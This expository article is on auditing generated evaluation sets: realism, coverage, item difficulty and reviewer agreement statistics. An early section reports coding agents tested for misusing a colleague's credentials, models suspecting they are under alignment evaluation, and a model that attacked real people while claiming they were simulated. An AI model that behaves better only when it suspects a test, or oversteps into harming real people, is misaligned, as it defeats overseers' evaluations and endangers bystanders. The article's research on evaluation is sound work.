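One way to make a scenario plausible is to invent less of it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for a user, do more than the user asked. They cut recorded sessions between people and coding agents partway through and had a language model write the user's next messages and the results of the agent's commands, while the agent under test supplied its own replies. Each continuation lasted at most three exchanges and led towards one of three situations: the agent needs to edit a locked file, finds a colleague's login details within reach, or deals with a user who asks questions without requesting any changes.

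Lim and Neo measured realism by having an LLM judge compare each transcript with 30 other real sessions and choose the more realistic of each pair. Ten of the 30 sessions contained misbehaviour by the agent, so misbehaviour alone would not mark a transcript as artificial. The judge assessed 90 continuations and the ten real sessions from which they came. With transcripts cut to equal length, it preferred the continuations in 44% of comparisons and their source sessions in 45%. At natural length, the figures were 42% and 43%. For scenarios that a model had built from scratch for the same three situations, the figure was only 29%.

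The continuations were almost as convincing as the real sessions they extended. Their win rate was 0.44, and the ten source sessions also fell below 0.5, perhaps because they happened to be less typical than the 30. A real session compared with other real sessions should win about half the time, but these results show why that baseline should be measured and not assumed.

Each continued transcript opens with text from its source, so the judge read much of the same real material in both versions, which makes the result less impressive. All 90 continuations also came from ten sessions, and 92% of the variation in their win rates lay between sessions. DeepSeek V4 Flash both wrote and judged the continuations, so it may have failed to detect patterns typical of its own writing. The study makes a good case for starting from real material, but it is weaker evidence that a model can invent realistic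 material on its own.

Lim and Neo also found that realism can reduce alignment. In some runs, the agent never came across the colleague's login details because the model writing the continuation did not force the agent to see them. Those sessions were believable, but they could not test whether the agent would misuse the details.

### What convinces a person may not convince the model

In a test of behaviour, the model under test also judges whether the situation is real. If it suspects a test, it may behave better than it otherwise would, which matters a great deal when the test is whether it would misuse a password. This matters little for a refund calculation, because the model has no obvious reason to do the sum differently.

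Recent models often have this suspicion. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its own values and conduct (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model could consider this possibility without believing it, and could act the same as it would have otherwise.

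Anthropic's own tests looked at whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice. 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

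More convincing scenarios may not solve the problem, because models can also mistake real situations for tests. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. What a model writes about its surroundings is therefore not reliable evidence of why it acts.

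Auditors can still measure suspicion if they have a baseline for it too. Lim and Neo searched all 900 of their continued sessions for signs that the agent suspected a test. They found five uncertain cases and no explicit statement of suspicion, compared with one flagged case in 100 real sessions. Their search could find only suspicions that the agent put into words.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret if the model suspects it is being tested, because the model might act differently when it believes nobody is checking.

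## How can an audit tell whether the whole set covers its subject?

A reviewer who approves every item in a sample still does not know whether the set covers its whole subject. For example, an item about a late train shows that the set covers delays, but not whether it also covers lost tickets.

A category may be missing from an audit because the sample missed it by chance or because the generator never wrote any items of that kind. A larger sample will eventually fix the first problem but not the second, so auditors also need to compare the set with something outside it.

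### Categories that the sample missed

Suppose a category makes up a share q of a large set, and auditors draw n items at random. Each draw misses the category with probability 1 − q, so the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Category's share of the set | Absent from 50 items | Absent from 100 items | Absent from 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | less than 0.01% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
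| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |

If a benchmark had 50 categories, each making up 2% of its items, a sample of 50 items would miss 18 categories on average, and a sample of 100 would miss about seven. Auditors would need 149 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from a given category, and one item is far too few to usefully bound that category's failure rate.

If every item has a category tag, a computer can count the tags across the whole set, so auditors don't need a sample to learn which categories are there. They still have to rely on a sample for differences that nobody has tagged. Suppose the rail company's reviewers sort their 100 audited items by the traveller's situation. They find 30 situations, such as a missed last train or a group booking, and eight of these appear only once. The reviewers then need to estimate how much of the set involves situations they have not seen.

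The Good–Turing estimate answers this question with a simple fraction:

estimated share of the set in unseen types = N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample. Here it is 8/100, so about 8% of the set, or 320 of the 4,000 items, involves situations that no reviewer has met. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking.

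The reasoning is that a type seen only once was nearly missed. A type with share q appears exactly once in n draws with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all types gives the expected value of N₁, and dividing by n gives the sum of q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. This is exactly the expected share of the set belonging to types absent from a sample of n − 1 items.

The estimate gives the share of items in unseen situations but not the number of those situations, so the unseen 8% could cover four situations or two hundred. The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers sort the items. If they treat every small variation as a new situation, nearly every situation will appear only once.

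### Categories that the generator never wrote

Suppose instead that the generator had written 800 items about each of only five situations. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include every situation many times. None would appear just once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. That would be correct, since the sample missed no situation in the set, but the set could still lack most of the situations that travellers face.

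Auditors therefore have to compare the set with something outside it. They can use a blueprint, a list of cases that experts drew up independently, or data from real use.

A blueprint is most useful if people who know the subject write it before they see any generated items. After filtering, the rail company counts the tags on all 4,000 remaining items and compares the shares with its blueprint. Staff then read 100 random items tagged "delays" and find that ten are really about cancellations, as Ana's was. Suppose a similar check of the other three tags finds no errors. If that 10% rate holds for all 2,000 items tagged "delays", about 200 of them belong under "cancellations".

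| Category | Intended share | Share by tag | Share after correcting tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Cancellations | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Missed connections | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| Lost tickets | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The share of items tagged as cancellations is exactly on target, but too many items are actually about cancellations. Lost-ticket items have less than a third of their intended share. Before ordering more of them, the company should count how many there were before filtering. If the generator wrote enough and the filters removed most of them, the company needs to find out why those items fail, because otherwise the filters may remove the new ones too.

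Human authors also mislabel items. *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge* examined a state school assessment in the American Midwest, where item writers rated how demanding their own items were. Some had misconceptions about the scale, and their ratings did not always match those of educator committees.

### Checking the blueprint itself

A set can match its blueprint perfectly and still have large gaps, because a broad category can contain only a narrow selection of items. For *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds items relevant to a described use across more than 20 benchmark suites. They point out that a "poetry" benchmark may never test haikus. When they changed a search from programming in Python to Go, they found far fewer items, so a good score for "programming" may mostly reflect skill in Python.

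The blueprint needs a second dimension for the outcome (full refund, partial refund or none) to catch a rail benchmark in which every delay earns a refund. The company should then count the items in each of the twelve combinations of category and outcome, not just the totals for each category and each outcome. Otherwise the benchmark could include many refusals, all about lost tickets, and never test whether an assistant can refuse a refund for a short delay.

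People who did not write the blueprint are more likely to notice what it lacks. For example, a ticket clerk could list the twenty most common refund disputes without looking at the blueprint, and the company could then check whether the blueprint covers each one.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, automated a search of this kind for three benchmarks that test whether AI agents use tools safely. They had a language model list possible sequences of tool use and turn them into test cases. They also condensed each benchmark into a short set of safety rules, which they gave to the agents under test. The agents still behaved unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases, and the researchers count these cases as gaps in the benchmarks' coverage. In some of them, an agent may have ignored a rule that applied, so the true gap could be smaller. The researchers do not claim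 that their own list is complete, because the number of possible unsafe interactions is unlimited.

### Webb's criteria from school testing

School authorities have a similar problem when they check whether an exam covers the curriculum. According to WestEd (2021), an American education research organisation, reviewers usually match each item to the curriculum first, then look for gaps in the whole pool of items.

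Norman Webb of the University of Wisconsin developed widely used criteria for such studies. They distinguish between standards, which are broad areas of the curriculum, and the specific objectives within each standard. Webb, in *Webb Alignment Criteria*, sets a minimum for each:

| Criterion | What reviewers check | Acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Whether the test has items on each standard | At least six items per standard |
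| Depth-of-knowledge consistency | Whether items are as demanding as the objectives they test | At least 50% at or above the objective's level |
| Range of knowledge | How many of a standard's objectives have an item | At least 50% |
| Balance of representation | How evenly the items are spread over the objectives that have any | An index of at least 0.7 |

Depth of knowledge has four levels, from recalling a fact to extended work such as designing an experiment. A longer task is not necessarily a deeper one. In Webb's example, a pupil who measures a river's temperature every day for a month and draws a graph is working at level 2, while a pupil who plans and carries out a study of the river is at level 4. This distinction is useful for generated items because a model can easily lengthen a refund case with details that don't affect the answer.

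The balance index compares each objective's share of the items with an equal share:

balance = 1 − ½ × Σ |1/O − sₖ|,

where O is the number of objectives that have at least one item, and sₖ is the share of items on objective k. Suppose the delay category has five objectives, one of which is refusing a claim when the delay is too short. The other four have 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the items. The index is 1 − ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.7, which is acceptable. The range is also acceptable, because four out of five objectives have items. Yet the set has no refusals at all. The index ignores objectives without items, so auditors should never report it without the range.

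These minimums suit a school exam that pupils have to finish in an hour or two. Webb chose six items per standard because, under his assumptions, two equivalent tests of that length would classify about 63% of pupils the same way. A benchmark with thousands of items has room for many more than six per category, and there is little reason to leave out half of the objectives. Webb (2007), in *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments*, says that the minimums rest on pragmatic decisions about how much alignment is good enough.

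The National Academies' *Keeping Score* (1999) argues that attention to balance helps keep tests from covering only the parts of a curriculum that are easy to assess. Benchmarks need balance criteria for the same reason, because a generator can fill a set with the kinds of item it produces most easily.

### Comparing a set with real cases

Real data can reveal a category that nobody thought to put in the blueprint. For *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) had access to about 63,000 notes that staff at an American housing agency had written about 1,682 clients. The notes were too private to publish, so the researchers used patterns they had measured in them to generate 3,137 notes about 87 invented clients for research, training and benchmarking.

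To measure coverage, the researchers represented each client's history as a list of numbers derived from facts in the notes. They counted a real client as covered if an invented client's history was similar enough, with a cut-off based on typical distances between real clients. The 54 invented clients with more than one note covered 4.3% of their real counterparts.

That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because 54 clients could never represent more than 1,300 varied histories. Lin and colleagues therefore drew 54 real clients at random and measured how many of the others they covered. The real clients covered 18.6%, and the invented ones about a quarter as much. For clients with only one note, the gap was much smaller, with the invented clients covering 26.3% and the real ones 31.7%. The generator did fairly well at single visits but captured few of the ways a case can develop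 over months or years.

A comparison of individual notes by meaning shows why reviewers might miss gaps in coverage. Most generated notes resembled real ones, but most real notes had no generated counterpart. About 69% of the generated notes fell within the range of the real ones, against 81% when real notes were compared with other real notes. The generated notes covered only 14% of the real ones, against 80% in the comparison between real notes. Eight social workers each judged whether three notes were real or generated, and they were right 15 times out of 24. They were judging plausibility, so their answers could not have revealed the missing cases.

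Email threads make up about 9% of the real notes, but the generator wrote none. Other gaps may be harder to find. When Lin and colleagues sorted clients into four broad clusters, the invented clients appeared in roughly the right proportions. However, the clusters were poorly separated, and they warn that this check cannot rule out a missing region.

### When auditors can see only a little real data

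When the real data are private, auditors may have to rely on a few people who inspect their own. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) generated photo albums for 50 invented people to test whether AI systems can work out facts about an album's owner, such as who a recurring face belongs to. Nobody could publish real albums with complete answers to such questions, so ten volunteers each inspected 200 photos from their own albums and listed 12 facts about themselves, with the evidence in the album for each. They reported only totals and categories, so no photo left their devices.

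The volunteers found every kind of evidence that the benchmark relies on. All ten albums contained people who appeared repeatedly, and 101 of the 120 facts required evidence from several photos. But the frequencies differed, with readable text appearing in a median of 17% of the real photos and 82.4% of the benchmark's.

This difference matters because text often supplies the names that go with the faces. Yan and colleagues tested its importance by removing some of the text, locations and faces from the records and shortening the captions. On the original records, their method scored 0.48 for identifying people and a long-context language model scored 0.23. On the degraded records, the scores were 0.40 and 0.43. They attribute the language model's improvement to its naming fewer people, with more of those names correct. Their method still scored higher at recovering facts about the owner.

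From a check with ten people, Yan and colleagues claim only that the structures in their benchmark exist in real albums, not that they occur equally often. They also say that 50 invented users are too few to represent rare demographic groups or less common cultures. The check looked in real albums for things that the benchmark contains, so it was not designed to find things that the benchmark lacks.

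### Measures of coverage

Yan and colleagues also report how evenly their invented users are spread, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

where pₖ is the share of category k and K is the number of categories. It is 1 if all the categories are the same size and 0 if everything falls into one. Occupations score 0.985. But K counts only the occupations that appear in the benchmark, so the absence of nurses, for example, would not lower the score.

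The measure also gives higher scores to more evenly distributed sets, including when the blueprint specifies an uneven split. A rail set that followed its blueprint exactly would score 0.92, while one with 25% in each category would score the maximum of 1.

Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, use entropy with a fixed list of categories, so that an empty one lowers the score. Their system generates questions for testing how well AI agents search a company's documents. They report four measures of coverage:

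- how evenly the questions are spread over the types of user they expect
- how evenly the questions are spread over combinations of purpose (such as finding a fact or comparing two rules) and the number of files and search steps needed
- the share of topic clusters in the documents that have no question
- the share of documents that belong to at least one cluster with five or more questions.

The CoverSynth paper compared its questions with existing sets, some written by people and some by another generator, on five document collections. The existing sets left 31% to 59% of topic clusters without a question, while CoverSynth left 0% to 18%. Size could explain part of the difference on one collection, where the existing set had 53 questions and CoverSynth's had 150. It cannot explain the difference on RepLiQA, a collection of invented documents, where the existing set was more than four times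 as large as CoverSynth's but left 57% of clusters without a question, compared with 2% for CoverSynth.

No single measure was enough to judge coverage. On a collection of legal documents, the existing question set left 59% of clusters empty, yet 99% of the documents belonged to a cluster with at least five questions. Both can be true because a long document may belong to several clusters. CoverSynth did worse on the second measure, with 76% of documents in such a cluster.

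The result for types of user is less convincing. CoverSynth scored 0.98 or 0.99 on every collection, while the existing sets scored between 0.54 and 0.87. But CoverSynth's own language models drew up the list of user types from the documents, and the system then wrote questions for the users on that list, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Any type of user the models overlooked would not lower the score. Sharma and colleagues leave a comparison with a broader reference to future work.

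### Valid items that miss the hard part

A set can have items in every category and still contain only the easy cases. A set about refunds might cover delays, cancellations and refusals without including a case in which two rules seem to conflict. Reviewers who check each item for validity will not flag this, since an easy question can be valid.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović tested this directly in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) by generating new versions of two human-written reading tests. DROP's questions require counting, comparing or calculating with quantities in a passage. CondaQA's questions are about what negated statements imply, for example whether a man could play his guitar after a fire that destroyed nearly everything "with the exception of a guitar". Both also include edited versions of passages or questions, which show whether a model still answers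 correctly when a small change alters the meaning.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions and edits. The researchers first gave it instructions based on those for the human authors, but these worked poorly, so they revised the prompts repeatedly. For each promising prompt, one of them checked 16 outputs against the original guidelines. They eventually had the model write eight questions per passage and used further model calls to select one that met the requirements. All 16 questions from the final DROP prompt were valid, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample of about 100. For CondaQA, 72.8% of the questions from the best prompt were valid in a sample of 114.

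The fall from 100% should not be surprising. If 88.7% of a prompt's questions are valid, a random sample of 16 has a 15% chance of being entirely valid. The researchers had also tried many prompts and kept the one that did best on the small sample, which made a lucky result more likely. Anyone who revises a prompt until a small sample looks perfect needs a fresh sample to estimate how many of the prompt's questions are valid.

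Next, 16 language-processing researchers compared generated questions and edits with human-written ones, without being told which was which. They chose the one that better fitted the specification, or declared a tie. They preferred the generated DROP questions in 25% of comparisons and the human ones in 19%, with ties in the rest. For CondaQA questions, the split was nearly even, at 35.5% and 32.3%. They also preferred the generated versions of most kinds of edit, but not of the DROP edits that added a reasoning step. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated material was simpler and closer to the guidelines, which human authors interpreted more freely.

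The researchers then gave both versions to five language models. They kept only generated questions that one researcher had judged valid and to which at least two of three crowdworkers gave the same answer. All five models scored higher on the generated questions.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
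| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The models' ranking also changed on CondaQA. GPT-4o went from last to first, and Llama from first to third. On a stricter measure, which requires correct answers for all four versions of a passage, Llama fell from first to last as its score dropped from 51.2% to 36.4%. This drop was the main exception to the pattern of higher scores on generated material.

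The CondaQA comparison has only 59 generated questions, so a single answer changes a score by 1.7 points, and the order of the top three models could easily be chance. For the DROP comparison, the researchers used human questions that came with suitable edits, and these turned out to be unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions from the whole DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The generated set was therefore much easier than the human questions it was compared with, but perhaps no easier than DROP in general.

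The experiment shows that reviewers' approval does not guarantee that a question is difficult. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the step-by-step prompts that made the questions valid may also have made them easier. They studied only validity and difficulty, and left coverage and diversity to later work.

### Do newer generators write harder items?

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2024, and much stronger generators are now available, but some of the newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, used GPT-4o to write questions for systems that search documents before answering. The systems consistently did better on these than on human-written questions. One human-written question was how many state parks Virginia has, a number that has changed over the years. The generated questions tended to be more specific,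 such as which award a named actor won at a particular festival.

Rankings from the generated questions agreed well with those from human questions when the systems differed in how they searched, but often disagreed when the systems used different language models. Each comparison included only four or five systems, so this is suggestive at best.

In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) found better agreement on rankings with a much larger set, nearly 63,000 documents that 25 language models wrote to test skills such as sorting texts by subject. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 on the generated documents, but only 0.51 on passages from old books and 0.56 on library catalogue records. Yet the ranking of 21 models on the generated documents correlated at 0.87 with their ranking on the books and 0.77 with their ranking on the catalogue records. Such a set can help someone choose between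 models, but its scores would greatly overstate how well the models will perform on a library's own records.

CoverSynth provides the main evidence on the other side. On RepLiQA, every search system found all the required documents for 91% of the human questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the generated questions, and CoverSynth deliberately varied how many documents and search steps they required. That design explains part of the gap, since a search system is more likely to miss a document when a question needs three. Faulty questions do not seem to explain the gap, because another model, given the right passages, correctly answered 91% of the generated questions and 90% of the human ones.

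The difference between these studies probably has as much to do with what the researchers asked for as with the strength of the model. Gill and colleagues refined their prompts for validity, while Sharma and colleagues explicitly aimed for varied difficulty.

Ratings of quality cannot answer this question. *CHIMERA* (2026) had two LLM judges compare problems generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by human experts. The judges gave the generated problems higher average scores, but they were rating overall quality, much as the human reviewers did for Gill and colleagues, so the scores do not show that the generated problems are as hard to solve.

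An audit should therefore measure difficulty separately. The blueprint can define difficulty levels in terms of the subject, such as how many refund rules a case involves and whether they conflict. Reviewers can then check that each level has enough items. Auditors can also run several models on the set and on a smaller number of real or expert-written items from the same categories. If the models do much better on the generated items, the set is probably missing harder cases. People should also read the items that most models get wrong, in case they only look hard because the question or answer key is faulty.

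## How far can the reviewers' judgements be trusted?

Reviewers can overlook a wrong answer key, or reject a good item because they misread it. Auditors also have to decide who reviews the items, what the reviewers see, how they answer and what happens when they disagree, and each decision can change the failure rate for the same items.

### Who should review?

Only someone who knows the refund rules can check an answer key. Lay reviewers are also easily swayed by a confident tone. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write in different tones and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did in their own careful labelling, and they missed more of them in assertive text.

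Experts also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

People who built the benchmark also make poor auditors, because they know what each item was supposed to say and may fill in a missing detail without noticing. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU*, which covers three Korean speech benchmarks they built with the help of language models. Four bilingual reviewers who had taken no part in the construction judged 360 items, with two reviewers for each.

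A team that has to use its own members as raters can at least include an outsider. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, used five raters, four of whom were authors. The fifth agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is mildly reassuring, but one outsider is limited evidence.

Reviewers also need practice with the criteria. In the protocol for *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three people with subject knowledge label each example independently after a training round. They discuss their training labels and then discard them, because people who have discussed an item can no longer judge it independently.

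### What should reviewers see?

An LLM judge may already have rated an item and explained its rating before a reviewer sees it. Showing reviewers that verdict might save time, but several recent experiments suggest that it would change their answers.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. When annotators worked without seeing GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of five chose only 40% of those labels. When annotators could see the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%. Seeing them did not make the annotators faster.

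The themes were open to interpretation, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. But Schroeder and colleagues also used the labels to grade GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A filter would also look better if auditors tested it against reviewers who had read its verdicts.

Wrong suggestions also sway experts on questions that have a right answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI rating. The wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

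AI advice can still help overall. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Their estimates improved on average, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. More experienced participants relied on the advice less.

Such influence is a bigger problem for an audit than for a clinic, because an audit is meant to find what the filters missed. Reviewers who adopt the filters' verdicts will miss the same faults.

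The amount of work each answer requires can also affect reviewers' judgements. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Kim and colleagues' form also made rejecting an item more work than accepting it, because only rejections required a reason. Asking for a short reason with every verdict would remove this incentive to pass items.

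The simplest protection is to hide the automatic verdict from reviewers. In the human check for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the reviewer labelled 400 claims without seeing the LLM judge's label, its reasoning or the name of the model under test. The researchers also shuffled the claims so that their order gave no clues.

In *RobustMAD* (2026), experts saw an LLM judge's score and explanation and said whether they agreed. The researchers chose this method because assigning five related scores from scratch would have been laborious. Experts can catch scores they find indefensible this way, but they may accept a score that they would never have given themselves.

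Auditors who want reviewers to use the filters' comments can show them after each reviewer has recorded a verdict, then ask for a second verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The auditors should use the first verdict to estimate the failure rate and the second to decide what to repair.

Reviewers may trust an item because they know it has passed the filters. The answer key can also sway them, because it too is a model's suggestion.

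### Yes or no, or a score?

Zheng and colleagues asked their two reviewers to say yes or no to whether each item had a fatal flaw, and to rate its ambiguity, answer key, solvability and format from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.32 for the yes/no question, but only 0.02 for the answer key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for solvability and −0.88 for ambiguity.

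A negative alpha means that the reviewers differed more than they would have if their scores had been shuffled at random. This can happen even when both reviewers think all the items are good. If one gives every item a 5 and the other gives every item a 4, alpha is close to −1. Zheng and colleagues suspect something similar happened, and they based their numerical results on the yes/no question.

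A yes/no answer doesn't record how sure a reviewer is. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked 290 users of a medical labelling platform to judge whether images showed cancerous blood cells. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images.

When the researchers combined nine yes/no answers for each image, they missed 28% of the cancerous cells. They missed fewer when they combined probabilities instead, because an answer of 40% still counted as some evidence of cancer. They also used images with known answers to correct the users' tendency to guess too low, and misses then fell to about 9%.

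It makes sense for an audit to ask reviewers whether each item fails and how sure they are. The yes/no verdicts give the failure rate, and items that reviewers pass hesitantly are good candidates for a second look.

### One set of votes, several failure rates

Suppose three reviewers judge each of the rail company's 100 items.

| Reviewers who reject the item | Number of items |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
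| One | 9 |
| Two | 4 |
| Three | 2 |

The failure rate is 15% if a single reviewer's rejection fails an item, 6% if a majority must reject it and 2% if all three must. A paper that reports only "6% of items failed" leaves out which rule it used.

The gap can be just as wide in real audits. Zheng and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 142 (97.3%) of the 146 items that both had fully labelled. They disagreed on the other four, so both must have flagged only one of the five items with a reported flaw. The same arithmetic gives the votes in Kim and colleagues' audit, where reviewers judged whether each item was answerable and, for the two benchmarks adapted from English, whether it sounded natural.

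| Audit question | Items with two verdicts | Both reject | One rejects | Failure rate, any rejection | Failure rate, both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: fatal flaw? | 146 | 1 | 4 | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Kim and colleagues: answerable? | 353 | 3 | 28 | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Kim and colleagues: natural? | 234 | 11 | 25 | 15.4% | 4.7% |

Kim and colleagues count every disagreement as a failure, which gives pass rates of 91.2% for answerability and 84.6% for naturalness. This is sensible, because a reviewer who spots a second correct answer is right even if the other reviewer missed it. They call these rates lower bounds, which is true relative to other voting rules, but the real rates could be lower if both reviewers missed some faults.

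The any-rejection rule, which fails an item if any reviewer rejects it, gets stricter as the panel grows. If each reviewer independently rejects 3% of good items by mistake, a panel of two will fail about 6% of good items and a panel of ten about 26%. Failure rates under this rule therefore can't be compared across panels of different sizes.

A majority rule removes many of these false alarms, but it works badly if most reviewers miss the fault. If each of three reviewers independently catches a fault with probability s, the chance that a majority catches it is

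s³ + 3s²(1 − s).

When each reviewer catches 60% of faults, the majority catches 65%. When each catches 30%, roughly the rate for the physicians who checked patient messages, the majority catches only 22%.

People tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Epping and colleagues found this effect in data from an earlier experiment in which students classified blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. This is a concern for benchmark audits, where fewer than one item in ten is often bad.

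A better procedure is to have another expert examine every item that anyone rejects, along with the reason given. This can remove false alarms without dismissing a fault that only one person noticed, although it can't find faults that everyone missed. Whichever procedure they use, auditors should publish the vote counts so that readers can apply a different rule.

### Why agreement coefficients fall when faults are rare

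Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree on most items even if they reject items at random. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

In Zheng and colleagues' audit, the reviewers disagreed on four of 146 items, so the observed disagreement Dₒ is 4/146, or 0.0274. Together they gave 292 verdicts. Six were flags, two on the item that both rejected and one on each of the other four, and the remaining 286 were passes. If someone drew two of these verdicts at random, the chance of getting one flag and one pass would be

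Dₑ = (2 × 6 × 286) / (292 × 291) = 0.0404.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0274/0.0404 = 0.32, as Zheng and colleagues report.

Alpha is just 0.32 despite 97.3% agreement because chance alone would produce disagreement on only about 4% of the items, which left the reviewers little room to do better. If they had still disagreed on four items but had both rejected half of the others, alpha would have been 0.95.

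With so few flags, changing the judgements on a single item can also shift alpha substantially. If the second reviewer had rejected one more of the four disputed items, alpha would have been 0.56. If neither reviewer had flagged the item that both rejected, it would have been −0.01.

Five flagged items are also too few to show whether the reviewers and the automatic checks agree about which generators are worse. The sample had 25 items from each of six generators. Zheng and colleagues compared the share of each generator's items that the reviewers flagged with the share that the automatic checks had removed from its full output. The rank correlation was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 1.00, which ranges from clear disagreement to a perfect match. The reviewers flagged no items from ByteDance's Doubao model. Had they flagged one, the correlation would have risen to 0.79.

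Kim and colleagues had the same problem with low coefficients. Their reviewers agreed about answerability on 92.1% of items, but Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.147. Kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₑ is about 90.7%, so the reviewers did only slightly better than chance.

The researchers preferred Gwet's AC1, which was 0.913. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of verdicts that are rejections. With q at 4.8%, the estimated chance agreement is only about 9%. Kim and colleagues argue that kappa's low value is a known effect of uneven verdicts, not a sign of unreliable reviewers.

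A low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, but they rarely agreed on bad items, which an audit is mainly meant to find. When one reviewer called an item unanswerable, the other did so only 18% of the time. The high AC1 mostly reflects their agreement about good items.

No single coefficient describes both kinds of agreement. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* marks every result where one label makes up at least 90% of the total, so that readers know to look at the counts.

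### From agreement to accuracy

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. Two people can interpret "half the fare" the same way and both miss the other reading. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, but between 28% and 38% when they could see the suggestions. Seeing the same suggestions made them agree more, but didn't necessarily make them more accurate.

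Disagreement also doesn't show which reviewer made the mistake. The 353 answerability verdicts included three joint rejections and 28 single ones. Assuming that reviewers are equally good and work independently, these counts fit two very different explanations. If every rejection was correct, each reviewer caught only about 18% of the bad items, and about 27% of all the items are bad. If only the three joint rejections were correct and the other 28 were false alarms, fewer than 1% of the items are bad.

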